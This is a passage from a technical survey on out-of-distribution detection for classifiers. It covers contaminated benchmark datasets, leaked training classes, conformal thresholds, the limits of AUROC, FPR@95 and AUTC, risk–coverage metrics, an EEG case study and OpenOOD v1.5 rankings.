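$$D_{\text{sem}}(x) = \min_{x' \in \text{ID}} \text{dist}(x_{\text{sem}}, x'_{\text{sem}}), \qquad D_{\text{cov}}(x) = \min_{x' \in \text{ID}} \text{dist}(x_{\text{cov}}, x'_{\text{cov}}).$$

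Dividing the semantic and covariate distances into eight levels each sorts the ImageNet-21K images into 64 groups. One can then hold the covariate level fixed and test whether detection improves as semantic distance increases. The result is only as reliable as the separation between semantic and covariate features. The groups with the smallest semantic distance also need checking by hand because they are the most likely to contain images of known classes.

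### Outliers that are too easy

On iNaturalist plants, the best detector for EVA02-L accepted 1.2% of the outliers. A dataset this easy can still reveal a broken detector, but it leaves hardly any room to distinguish between good ones, whereas near-OOD sets leave more.

Vaze and colleagues (2022) chose the classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) by their distance from ImageNet's classes in the WordNet hierarchy. The benchmark has an easy and a hard version, each with a thousand classes. SSB-hard is one of the most common near-OOD tests for ImageNet, but 41.6% of the inspected images showed known objects. A high FPR@95 on it can therefore result from a detector failing to flag new objects or from it correctly accepting known ones.

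Cleaning the test sets changes how they rank in difficulty for EVA02-L. On the cleaned samples, SSB-hard is harder than SSB-easy, with an FPR@95 of 24.0% compared with 7.3%. Contamination hid most of this difference in the full datasets, where the rates are 33.1% and 30.0%. Species looked harder than both SSB sets before cleaning, but was easier than SSB-hard afterwards.

#### Fi-ImageNet-1k

The hardest set so far comes from ImageNet itself. Each of the 50,000 images in its validation set is labelled with one of a thousand classes, but some of the images show none of those classes. The ReImageNet project recently had people relabel the whole set, and they could not assign 2,597 of the images to any class. Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for real outliers among these.

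Two annotators judged each image independently. They had a description written by a language model, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and lists of the ImageNet classes most likely to be confused with the image. They accepted an image as OOD only if they could name what it showed and saw no known object anywhere in it. If they disagreed, a third person joined them, and all three had to agree.

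They accepted 655 images, found a known object in 962, and set aside 980 as ambiguous. Even among the 474 images that the earlier annotators had marked as belonging to no ImageNet class, 41.6% showed a known object. One round of human labelling is evidently not enough for images this difficult.

The accepted images cover 522 different things. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, and was originally labelled "electric ray". Another shows a tayra, a relative of the weasel, and was labelled "weasel". Some subjects are less closely related to their labels, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

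Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers. The lowest FPR@95 on the new set was 64.4%. It came from the relative Mahalanobis distance, with features scaled to length 1, on a linear classifier using features from DINOv3-7B, a very large network. Another 22 classifiers did no better. EVA02-L reached 16.9% on NINCO but no lower than 65.0% on the new set.

The 64.4% figure applies only to classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. A vision-language model represents images and short texts in the same feature space, so it can classify an image by finding the closest class name. Rozumnyi and colleagues also gave such models a list of names for things outside ImageNet, and rejected an image if too much of its similarity was to names on this list. The best FPR@95 was 51.3% when a language model supplied about 20 easily confused alternatives for each known class, and adding names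 from WordNet lowered it to 51.2%.

The same vision-language model accepted only 6.0% of the images when the list included the correct names of the 522 outliers. No real system could have those names in advance, but the result suggests that the images contain enough information to recognise them. The result is probably a little optimistic, since the annotators kept only images they could name, often with a language model's help.

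655 images are enough to show that the set is hard. If the true rate is $p$ and the test has $n$ images, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is 1.9 points at 65%. The 95% margin of error is therefore less than 4 points, and the next-hardest dataset for EVA02-L was 16.8 points easier. But the best two detectors on a given classifier were usually within 3 points of each other, so the set is too small to settle which of them is better.

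It's also debatable whether these images are out of distribution. They show things for which the classifier has no correct label, but ImageNet's makers collected the training images in the same way as the validation images, and presumably made the same mistakes. If 1.3% of the training images are like these 655, there are about 17,000 of them. For a network trained on fish wrongly labelled "electric ray", another such fish is arguably in distribution. Mislabelled training data may therefore explain part of the high error rates, and a network trained on correct labels might detect the same kinds of fish more easily.

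### A trained class labelled as an outlier

The training data can overlap with the outliers much more directly if someone creates a near-OOD test by treating a known class as the outlier class but forgets to remove it from training. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes such a case in a test on scanned documents. The detector recorded how a document classifier's features changed when parts of the network were switched off, and computed the Mahalanobis distance of these changes from those of the training documents. With memos as the outliers, its AUROC was 0.326, far worse than guessing.

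The classifier had trained on memos, and memos were among the documents used to fit the detector. Balachandran deleted them, trained five new classifiers and repeated the test:

| Detector | AUROC with memos in training | AUROC with memos removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis distance of the changes | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the features | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.634 | 0.924 |

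The detector had correctly scored the memos as in-distribution. Removing three other document classes in the same way gave AUROCs between 0.818 and 0.891, and experiments on newsgroup texts showed no inversion either.

An AUROC far below 0.5 is a good reason to suspect this mistake, but the mistake does not always produce one. Suppose that a detector is fitted on $K$ equally large classes, and let $A_k$ be its AUROC when class $k$ plays the outlier against the others. For any two classes, the probability that a member of the first scores higher than a member of the second and the probability of the reverse add up to 1 (counting ties as half). Averaging over all the classes therefore gives

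$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k = \frac{1}{2}.$$

A class's AUROC is below 0.5 if its features are typical and above 0.5 if they are unusual. Balachandran's tests on five CIFAR-10 classes fit this pattern. With a ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs from 0.25 for automobiles to 0.73 for cats, with a mean of 0.48. The 0.73 for cats would not look suspicious in a near-OOD test.

#### Diagnosing the leak

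Balachandran proposes a rule for finding leaked classes without retraining the network. The rule flags supposed outliers if a linear probe trained with labels separates them from the ID data with an AUROC of at least 0.95, while Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours both stay below 0.65. This gap is meant to indicate that the network learned to distinguish the class, but the detectors treat it as ID.

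In 52 controlled tests with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rule caught 18 of 20 leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It missed the cats on both CIFAR-10 networks. The false alarm came from a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, a clean pair that is hard to tell apart. The tests share only four networks, so these rates are imprecise. The rule did less well on the document classifiers that inspired it, flagging only two of the five when applied to their ordinary features.

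A more reliable version is to refit the detector without the suspect class and leave the network unchanged. When Balachandran did this for the 20 controlled leaks, the rule flagged none of them, and the better of the two detectors had an AUROC between 0.81 and 1.00. Those values should not replace the faulty result, because the network was still trained on the class, and only retraining it without that class would make the class unseen. If the labels of the fitting data are available, comparing them with the outlier classes is simpler than either test.

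Balachandran also applied the rule to 24 standard pairs of image datasets and found no leak, only the false alarm just mentioned. But one of the outlier sets for the CIFAR-10 networks was STL-10, which shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The rule raised no alarm for this pair, and the detectors reached AUROCs of about 0.8, mostly by rejecting images of known classes that came from a different source. The rule, which finds classes in the data used to fit the detector, can't be relied on to find known objects in the test set.

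Ascarate and colleagues (2026) proposed a different diagnostic, a leakage index based on neighbours in feature space. In Balachandran's version, the index of a supposed outlier is the share of its 50 nearest neighbours that are ID. If 46 of a memo's neighbours are other memos and four are letters, which are ID, the index is 0.08. On the 52 controlled tests, the index averaged 0.087 for leaks and 0.094 for clean cases. It distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.995 for Balachandran's own score.

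The comparison is less one-sided than it looks from these numbers. The index measures whether the outliers overlap with ID classes in feature space, but a class the network has learned usually forms its own cluster, even if it is in the fitting data. Balachandran designed the controlled tests around leaks of such classes and used a reimplementation of the index. A low value is therefore no evidence against a leak, but a high value may still be a sign of outliers that the network cannot tell from known classes.

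### Checking a test set

These checks go from the cheapest to the most laborious, and a serious fault at any step is worth fixing before going on:

1. **Compare the classes.** List the classes in the network's training data and in the data used to fit the detector, and look for each outlier class among them. Include synonyms, broader and narrower terms, and different names for the same thing. If an outlier class was in the training data, remove it and retrain, or choose another class.
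2. **Compare the processing.** Put the ID images and the outliers through the same resizing, cropping and compression. Then run the detectors on a few networks with random weights and look for AUROCs far from 0.5.
3. **Inspect a random sample.** Look at about 400 images from each outlier collection and mark each one as a real outlier, a known object or unclear. If none of 400 shows a known object, the true share is very likely below 1%. If many do, inspect the whole collection or replace it. For difficult images, have two people judge independently, and report how many unclear images they left out.
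4. **Run simple detectors.** Test MSP and the energy score on each outlier class separately. If both reject nearly everything, add classes that are closer to the known ones. An AUROC well below 0.5 is a reason to go back to the first step.
5. **Look at the mistakes.** Inspect the outliers that the detectors accept with the highest scores, since known objects missed earlier are likely to be among them. Inspect as many rejected images as well. Removing only faulty images that one detector accepted would favour that detector over the others.
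6. **Add the synthetic images.** Black, white and grey images take a few minutes to make. Report these results separately, along with the error rate and number of images for each outlier class.

A food classifier's developers might find at the third step that a fifth of their selfies include a plate of spaghetti. Before labeling those selfies, the developers have to decide whether the system should accept them, which depends on what its users want.

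## Setting the threshold and counting the errors

Developers can set a detector's threshold with in-distribution (ID) data alone. They can determine from these data what share of ID inputs the detector will wrongly reject, but not how many out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs it will accept.

### A threshold from ID data

The simplest method is to score some ID images that played no part in training and put the threshold near the low end of their scores. *Conformal* methods turn this into a guarantee. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the scores of the held-out images. The p-value of a new input $x$ is

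$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \le s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

and the detector rejects $x$ if $p(x) \le \alpha$. With 999 held-out images and $\alpha = 0.05$, this means rejecting every input that scores below the 50th-lowest held-out score. If a new image comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so the chance that it is among the lowest 50 is 5%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives this recipe, which works for any score.

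The 5% is an average over all the sets of images that the developers might have held out. The true rate varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points for sets of 999 images and 2.2 points for sets of 99. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) shows how to choose a more cautious threshold. To be 90% sure that the detector rejects at most 5% of ID inputs, the developers would use the 41st-lowest of the 999 scores instead of the 50th.

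Outliers accidentally included in the held-out set usually make the threshold too low, as *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains. If 20 of the 999 images are outliers with the lowest scores, the 50th-lowest score is the 30th-lowest among the ID images. The detector then rejects about 3% of ID inputs and accepts more outliers than it should.

A change in the ID inputs is more serious, because the guarantee assumes that new ID images resemble the held-out ones. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested a similar guarantee on a CIFAR-100 classifier. They chose a threshold to keep the error rate among accepted images below 15%. The threshold worked on ordinary test images but began to fail when they corrupted the images.

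### What the usual metrics measure

AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common outliers are, which makes it useful for comparing scores. But it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, such as one that rejects half of all ID inputs.

FPR@95 is measured at a single threshold, the one that rejects 5% of ID inputs, so it doesn't give the error rate for a system that can reject only 0.5%. The two metrics often agree on the best detector, as they did for eight of nine kinds of anomaly in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error.

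The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) depends on how common outliers are in the test set. If outliers are the positive class, *precision* is the share of rejected inputs that are outliers, and *recall* is the share of outliers that the detector rejects. Liang and colleagues report one area with outliers as the positive class and another with ID inputs as the positive class. Random guessing gives an area equal to the share of positives, so 0.5 is no better than chance on a balanced test but far better than chance if only 1% of inputs are positive. An AUPR therefore applies only to the mix of inputs in the test set.

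### One detector and two mixtures

Take a stream of 100,000 inputs, 1% of which are OOD. The threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR@95 is 60%. Calling each rejection an alarm, one can count the errors and compare them with those of the same detector when half the inputs are OOD:

| | 1% OOD | 50% OOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ID inputs | 99,000 | 50,000 |
| OOD inputs | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| ID inputs rejected (false alarms) | 4,950 | 2,500 |
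| OOD inputs rejected (correct alarms) | 400 | 20,000 |
| OOD inputs accepted (missed) | 600 | 30,000 |
| All alarms | 5,350 | 22,500 |
| Precision of the alarms | 7.5% | 89% |

AUROC and FPR@95 are the same in both columns. In the first, however, a person who checks the alarms finds about 12 ordinary inputs for every outlier. If $\pi$ is the share of outliers in the stream, $R$ the share of outliers that the detector rejects, and $F$ the share of ID inputs that it rejects, then

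$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

At this threshold, a better score could raise precision to at most 17%, because the 4,950 false alarms would remain even if the detector rejected all 1,000 outliers. Reaching 50% precision with 400 correct alarms requires rejecting at most 0.4% of ID inputs, so the threshold in FPR@95 is too strict for a stream like this.

Plain accuracy isn't a good guide either. The detector makes 5,550 errors, whereas accepting every input would make only 1,000. The detector prevents 400 misses but raises 4,950 false alarms, so it is worth using only if missing an outlier is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. Metrics that weight ID and OOD inputs equally hide this trade-off. They include the balanced accuracy of Shafaei and colleagues and the detection error in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*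 (2018).

Base rates can also change which detector is preferable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are synthetic, one detector used alone has a precision of 57%, while an ensemble, whose false alarm rate is 9.4 times higher, has a precision of 13%.

A surveillance video detector scores every frame, so false alarms add up quickly. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports a median of 26,406 false alarms per hour at the threshold that catches 90% of anomalous frames, even when the training and test videos came from the same dataset. At ten frames per second, that is nearly three quarters of all frames. A guard would probably see a run of flagged frames as one alarm, so the count overstates the guard's workload, but the detector is still unusable at this threshold.

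#### Controlling the share of false alarms

If inputs arrive in batches, one can limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The standard procedure sorts the p-values of the $m$ inputs and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$. It then rejects the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that conformal p-values allow this control even when the proportion of outliers is unknown.

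The procedure needs a lot of held-out data. Rejecting 400 of 100,000 inputs at a false discovery rate of 10% requires p-values of 0.0004 or less. With $n$ held-out images, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so the developers need at least 2,499. If the score separates outliers poorly, the procedure may reject nothing. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives bounds that hold for all thresholds at once, which lets an operator look at the alarms before choosing a threshold.

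### Equal AUROC, different usefulness

Two detectors can have the same AUROC and make very different errors. Suppose detector A gives 40% of outliers a lower score than any ID input and scores the other 60% like ID inputs. Detector B gives all outliers scores like those of the lowest-scoring 60% of ID inputs. Both have an AUROC of 0.70.

| ID inputs rejected | Outliers rejected by A | Outliers rejected by B |
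| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 40% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 43% | 8% |
| 60% | 76% | 100% |

In the stream with 1% outliers, the first row is the strictest useful setting for A, with 99 false alarms and about 400 correct ones, for a precision of 80%. B also produces 99 false alarms but only two correct ones. B is better only for a system that can tolerate rejecting more than 37.5% of its ordinary inputs. A's FPR@95 is 57%, close to the 60% in the worked example, so a detector with a mediocre FPR@95 may work well at a different threshold.

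AUROC also doesn't measure how far apart the scores of ID inputs and outliers lie. One detector might score all ID inputs between 0.991 and 0.999 and all outliers between 0.980 and 0.990, while another scores ID inputs between 0.8 and 1 and outliers between 0 and 0.2. Both have an AUROC of 1, but a threshold of 0.5 separates the groups only for the second detector, and small changes in the scores could make the groups overlap for the first.

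Humblot-Renaux and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, propose a metric that reflects this difference, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It requires scores between 0 and 1. One plots the share of outliers accepted and the share of ID inputs rejected against the threshold, and averages the areas under the two curves:

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{\text{AUFPR} + \text{AUFNR}}{2}.$$

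Lower is better. In one of their examples, the model with the worst AUTC had an AUROC of over 95%.

The formula has a simpler form. The area under the first curve is the mean score of the outliers, $\bar s_{\text{OOD}}$, and the area under the second is 1 minus the mean score of the ID inputs, $\bar s_{\text{ID}}$. Therefore

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\bar s_{\text{ID}} - \bar s_{\text{OOD}})}{2}.$$

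If the scores are evenly spread over their ranges, AUTC is 0.495 for the detector with the narrow gap and 0.1 for the other.

Because AUTC depends only on the mean score of the ID inputs and the mean score of the outliers, it can give a better score to a detector that makes more errors. A detector that gives every ID input 0.6 and every outlier 0.4 separates them perfectly and has an AUTC of 0.40. Another detector gives a score of 1 to 65% of ID inputs and 35% of outliers, and 0 to the rest. It misclassifies 35% of inputs but has an AUTC of 0.35, which is better because lower values are better.

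Rescaling the scores also changes AUTC. Stretching the range from 0.98 to 1 into the range from 0 to 1 improves the first detector's AUTC from 0.495 to 0.25, although a threshold at the same ID quantile would reject the same images. Scores without fixed limits, such as the energy score, need rescaling before one can compute AUTC. The metric is most informative when developers have to use one fixed threshold on a given scale, and much less informative when they set the threshold from ID data.

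*Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), which adopts AUTC for arc welding, points out that the metric does not measure whether the model classifies ID inputs correctly. Neither do AUROC and FPR@95.

### Detecting outliers or detecting errors

Jaeger and colleagues argue that this omission makes the usual tests unsuitable for their stated purpose. Researchers typically present OOD detection as a way to prevent classifier failures, so their evaluations should count failures, but they usually measure how well a score separates datasets.

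Their preferred metric is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). *Coverage* is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and *risk* is the error rate among them. AURC averages the risk over all levels of coverage. Suppose a classifier gets three of four images right, and the system accepts the images one by one, from the highest score to the lowest. If the misclassified image has the lowest score, the risks are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 0.06. If it has the second-lowest score, the risks are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.15.

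AURC also shows when a method makes the classifier worse. Some confidence methods alter training and may cause new errors that are easy to detect. Such errors raise the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions, even though the system as a whole makes more mistakes.

Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores on ordinary test images, corrupted images, new kinds of known classes, and entirely new classes. No method beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP) across the whole range. With vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100, using the Mahalanobis distance instead of MSP improved AURC from 0.255 to 0.222 when the outliers came from Tiny ImageNet, but worsened it from 0.070 to 0.158 on new kinds of known classes. The comparison doesn't include ReAct, ViM, or the many scores published since, so it doesn't show how they would perform.

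MSP is also sensitive to rounding. When logits are large, softmax at the usual 32-bit precision rounds many confidences to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MSP separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 86% at 32 bits and 95% at 64 bits. Some published advantages over MSP may therefore be partly due to rounding.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin and colleagues used the true ID and OOD labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector and measured what share of the classifier's errors it caught. In 18 tests with new classes, its median recall was below 93%, because it accepted every ID image that the classifier got wrong. Recall also depends on the share of outliers. In the stream with 1% outliers, a classifier that is right on 90% of ID inputs makes 9,900 errors on them, so a perfect OOD detector would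 catch only 1,000 of 10,900 errors, or 9%.

With covariate shift, a perfect OOD detector also rejects correct predictions. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images in several steps, and the first step lowered the classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%. Rejecting all images at that brightness would discard four correct predictions for every wrong one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) also concludes that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for model errors.

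#### Why one might reject a correct output

Safety engineers have a reason to reject unfamiliar inputs even when the classifier would have labelled them correctly. Hodge and colleagues point out that engineers can't assume safety guarantees hold outside the conditions a system was designed for. The system therefore needs to recognise when it has left those conditions. A car that happens to handle an unexpected snowstorm correctly for a minute gives little assurance about the next minute.

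*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the network's internal features. An aircraft's landing system should discard a prediction if the features it normally relies on, such as those for a runway, are absent, even if the image and output look normal. Without those features, the prediction could be accurate only by luck.

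Counting errors is the better test if labelled data cover the conditions that the system will meet. However, an error count doesn't measure performance in conditions missing from the test. For an aircraft or a medical device, where one error can be disastrous, that is a good reason to reject unfamiliar inputs as well. Rejecting them makes the system available less often, and the evaluation should report how many correct predictions are rejected.

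### Penalising both kinds of accepted error

A system can also aim to reject both outliers and ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best possible rule for this. It rejects an input when

$$r(x) + \lambda\,\frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}$$

is above a threshold. Here $r(x)$ is the probability that the label is wrong if the input is ID, the fraction shows how much more likely the input is under the OOD distribution than under the ID one, and $\lambda$ sets the relative importance of the two. A photograph of a cat and a dog together has a high $r(x)$ and a small fraction. For an airplane that looks like a dog to the classifier, it is the other way round.

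In practice, the OOD distribution is unknown, so developers have to approximate both terms. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, use two scores with a threshold each, such as MSP for $r(x)$ and ViM for the fraction. The system accepts an input only if it passes both. They define risk as

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{accepted ID errors} + \text{accepted outliers}}{\text{all accepted inputs}}.$$

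In the earlier stream with 1% outliers, a classifier that is right on 90% of ID inputs has a risk of 10.9% without a detector. If the detector from the worked example rejects correct and incorrect ID predictions at the same rate, it accepts 9,405 ID errors and 600 outliers, which gives a risk of 10.6%. A perfect OOD detector would reduce the risk only to 10%. Unless outliers are common or especially harmful, most of the possible improvement comes from catching ID errors. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) therefore lets users set the relative weight of the two kinds of error.

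Li, Sha and colleagues summarise performance with two metrics, DS-AURC and DS-F1, where DS stands for "double scoring". DS-AURC averages the lowest achievable risk over all levels of ID coverage. DS-F1 is the highest achievable F1 score, the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of accepted inputs that are ID and correctly labelled, and the share of ID inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly. Both metrics depend on how many outliers the test set contains.

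Both also choose their thresholds on the test data, so adding a second score can never make them worse, and any improvement is partly due to this choice. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, adding a second score to MSP raised DS-F1 on near-OOD sets from 67.4% to at most 67.7%, and on far-OOD sets from 57.0% to at most 59.2%.

In a more realistic test, thresholds were chosen on CIFAR-10 outliers and applied to MNIST outliers. F1 was 24.4% with MSP alone, 24.9% with ReAct alone and 26.0% with both. Choosing both thresholds on the MNIST test itself would have given 31.9%. Combining the scores therefore gained 1.1 points over ReAct alone, much less than the 5.9 points lost from not knowing the outliers in advance.

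A score can help reduce prediction errors even if it is useless for detecting a shift. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, found AUROCs close to chance on average, but for every detector reported in its risk–coverage analysis, rejecting the lowest-confidence samples typically lowered the prediction error more than rejecting samples at random. Conversely, *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) gives an example in which the score with the best results on every OOD metric leads to more errors among the accepted inputs.

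### The EEG study

In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) measured both abilities on the same electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings, which capture the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They trained a classifier to label two-second segments as normal or abnormal, using a hospital dataset with more than 2,300 participants. For OOD data, they altered the test recordings in ways that can happen by accident, such as using a wrong sampling rate, swapping channels or applying an extra filter. These are covariate shifts because the patient's diagnosis stays the same.

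MSP had an AUROC close to 0.5 for most of the alterations. Changing the sampling rate from 100 to 200 Hz gave an AUROC of 0.38, so MSP tended to be higher on the altered segments than on the originals. The best detector was Signal in the Noise (SITN), which uses a generative model trained without diagnoses. SITN converts a recording into noise with this model and checks whether the result looks like the random noise used in training. Its AUROC for the changed sampling rate was 0.99.

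On the unaltered recordings, MSP was instead the better predictor of accuracy. Segments with a higher MSP were more likely to have a correct label, except at the very highest confidences, while SITN predicted little outside the most unusual 1% of segments.

Bomatter and Gouk then let the system reject inputs. They set SITN's threshold from ID data, aiming to reject 1%, and also rejected segments for which the calibrated MSP gave less than a 60% chance of a correct label. The mixed test contained the original segments and their copies at the wrong sampling rate:

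| Rejection by | Accepted, originals only | Accuracy, originals only | Accepted, mixed | Accuracy, mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| MSP | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Half of the mixed inputs are altered, so an overall accuracy of 67.5% means the classifier was right on only about 54.5% of the altered ones, not much better than a coin toss. MSP accepted about 90% of the altered inputs, a slightly higher rate than for the originals. SITN accepted about 0.5% of the altered inputs.

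These results are strong evidence that a score can predict ordinary mistakes and still miss a shift that makes the classifier nearly useless, but they are weaker evidence of how often that happens, because the table covers only one alteration. MSP did particularly badly on that alteration, and some of the others hurt accuracy less. SITN is also Bomatter and Gouk's own method. None of the alterations introduces a new class, so the results don't contradict MSP's better performance on image benchmarks with unseen objects.

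The 50/50 mix matters here as well. If only 1% of segments had the wrong sampling rate, SITN would raise about 1,485 false alarms and 995 correct alarms per 100,000 segments, a precision of 40%. But a wrong setting would affect every segment from a machine, so the share of outliers might be zero at most hospitals and 100% at one. An average across hospitals would not describe either case.

### What an evaluation report should state

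A reader can judge whether a detector suits a particular system if the report gives the following:

- Which inputs the detector should reject, and whether they include unfamiliar inputs that the classifier labels correctly.
- Whether high scores mean ID or OOD, and which group is the positive class in FPR@95.
- How many held-out ID inputs the developers used to set the threshold, what rejection rate they aimed for, and what rate they got on other ID inputs.
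- Which outliers, if any, they used to choose the threshold or other parameters.
- The number of correct alarms, false alarms and missed outliers per 100,000 inputs, for several plausible shares of outliers and separately for each outlier collection.
- The share of outliers rejected when the detector rejects 0.1%, 1% and 5% of ID inputs, next to the AUROC.
- The classifier's accuracy on ID and covariate-shifted inputs, before and after rejection, and the share of each that the system accepts.
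- Accepted outliers and accepted ID errors as separate numbers, with the relative cost of each if the report combines them.
- The same results for a system that accepts everything and for one that uses MSP, computed with 64-bit logits.
- Margins of error based on the number of independent patients, cameras or sites, since a thousand segments from one patient contain much less information than one segment from each of a thousand.

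## Comparing detectors across networks and pretraining

Picking the detector at the top of a published ranking works only if the ranking stays much the same when the outliers, the classifier or its training change. This is often hard to check from published results. Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than 100 papers from major conferences and found no consistent pattern. Two detectors that each beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP) in their own papers may therefore never have been tested on the same datasets.

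### The results of OpenOOD v1.5

OpenOOD v1.5 gives every detector the same tests. It has four ID datasets, each with fixed near-OOD and far-OOD sets:

| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, house numbers, textures, Places365 | ResNet-18 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, house numbers, textures, Places365 | ResNet-18 |
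| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | ResNet-18 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | ResNet-50 |

ImageNet-1K is the usual thousand-class ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset that takes less computation. For the CIFAR-10 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlapped with the known classes. They also left out the resized images used in early tests of ODIN because those images contain obvious artefacts.

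The software covers about 40 methods. These are the AUROCs of ten post-hoc detectors, with the near-OOD average first and the far-OOD average second:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Largest logit | 87.5 / 91.1 | 81.1 / 79.7 | 82.9 / 91.1 | 76.5 / 89.6 |
| Energy score | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
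| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 79.9 / 79.3 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 89.8 / 92.2 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 82.6 / 88.1 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 75.0 / 81.7 | 78.7 / 91.3 | 72.1 / 92.7 |
| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 81.9 / 92.3 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
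| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

Six of the ten detectors come first in at least one of the eight comparisons. ASH is the best of them on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10. On near-OOD images, the nearest-neighbour score is the best for CIFAR-10 but beats only the plain Mahalanobis distance for ImageNet-1K. On far-OOD images, replacing MSP with ASH adds 10.5 points for ImageNet-1K and subtracts 12.2 points for CIFAR-10.

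Methods that change the training show a similar pattern. RotPred also trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated. It scored 92.7% and 96.6% on CIFAR-10, better than any post-hoc detector, but on ImageNet-1K it scored 76.5% and 90.0%, below ASH.

Some differences in the table are too small to interpret. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks for each of the smaller benchmarks. On far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, the energy score has a standard deviation of 0.9 points across these networks, so its half-point lead over MSP means little. The ImageNet-1K figures come from a single network and so have no standard deviation, but the largest gaps are probably real. The near-OOD averages for ImageNet also depend heavily on SSB-hard, where more than 40% of the images that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected showed known objects.

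Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear winner partly to inconsistent evaluation in earlier work. Their own tests are consistent and still produce no winner, so they must mean that inventors optimised their detectors for different tests.

They also timed the detectors on batches of 200 images. MSP, the largest logit and ReAct added little to the classifier's running time, but some others, including the nearest-neighbour score and ASH, could take orders of magnitude longer. ASH's slowness is surprising because its arithmetic is so simple, and it may be partly due to the implementation.

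#### The full-spectrum setting

In the full-spectrum setting, the outliers stay the same, but the ID test set also includes images with three kinds of covariate shift. ImageNet-C has artificial corruptions such as blur, ImageNet-R has drawings and other renditions, and ImageNet-V2 has newly collected photographs of the same classes. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors on ImageNet-1K falls by more than 10 points. For MSP it falls from 76.0% to 60.8%, and on far-OOD images from 85.2% to 72.3%. MOS, which groups the classes into a two-level hierarchy, has the smallest fall, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

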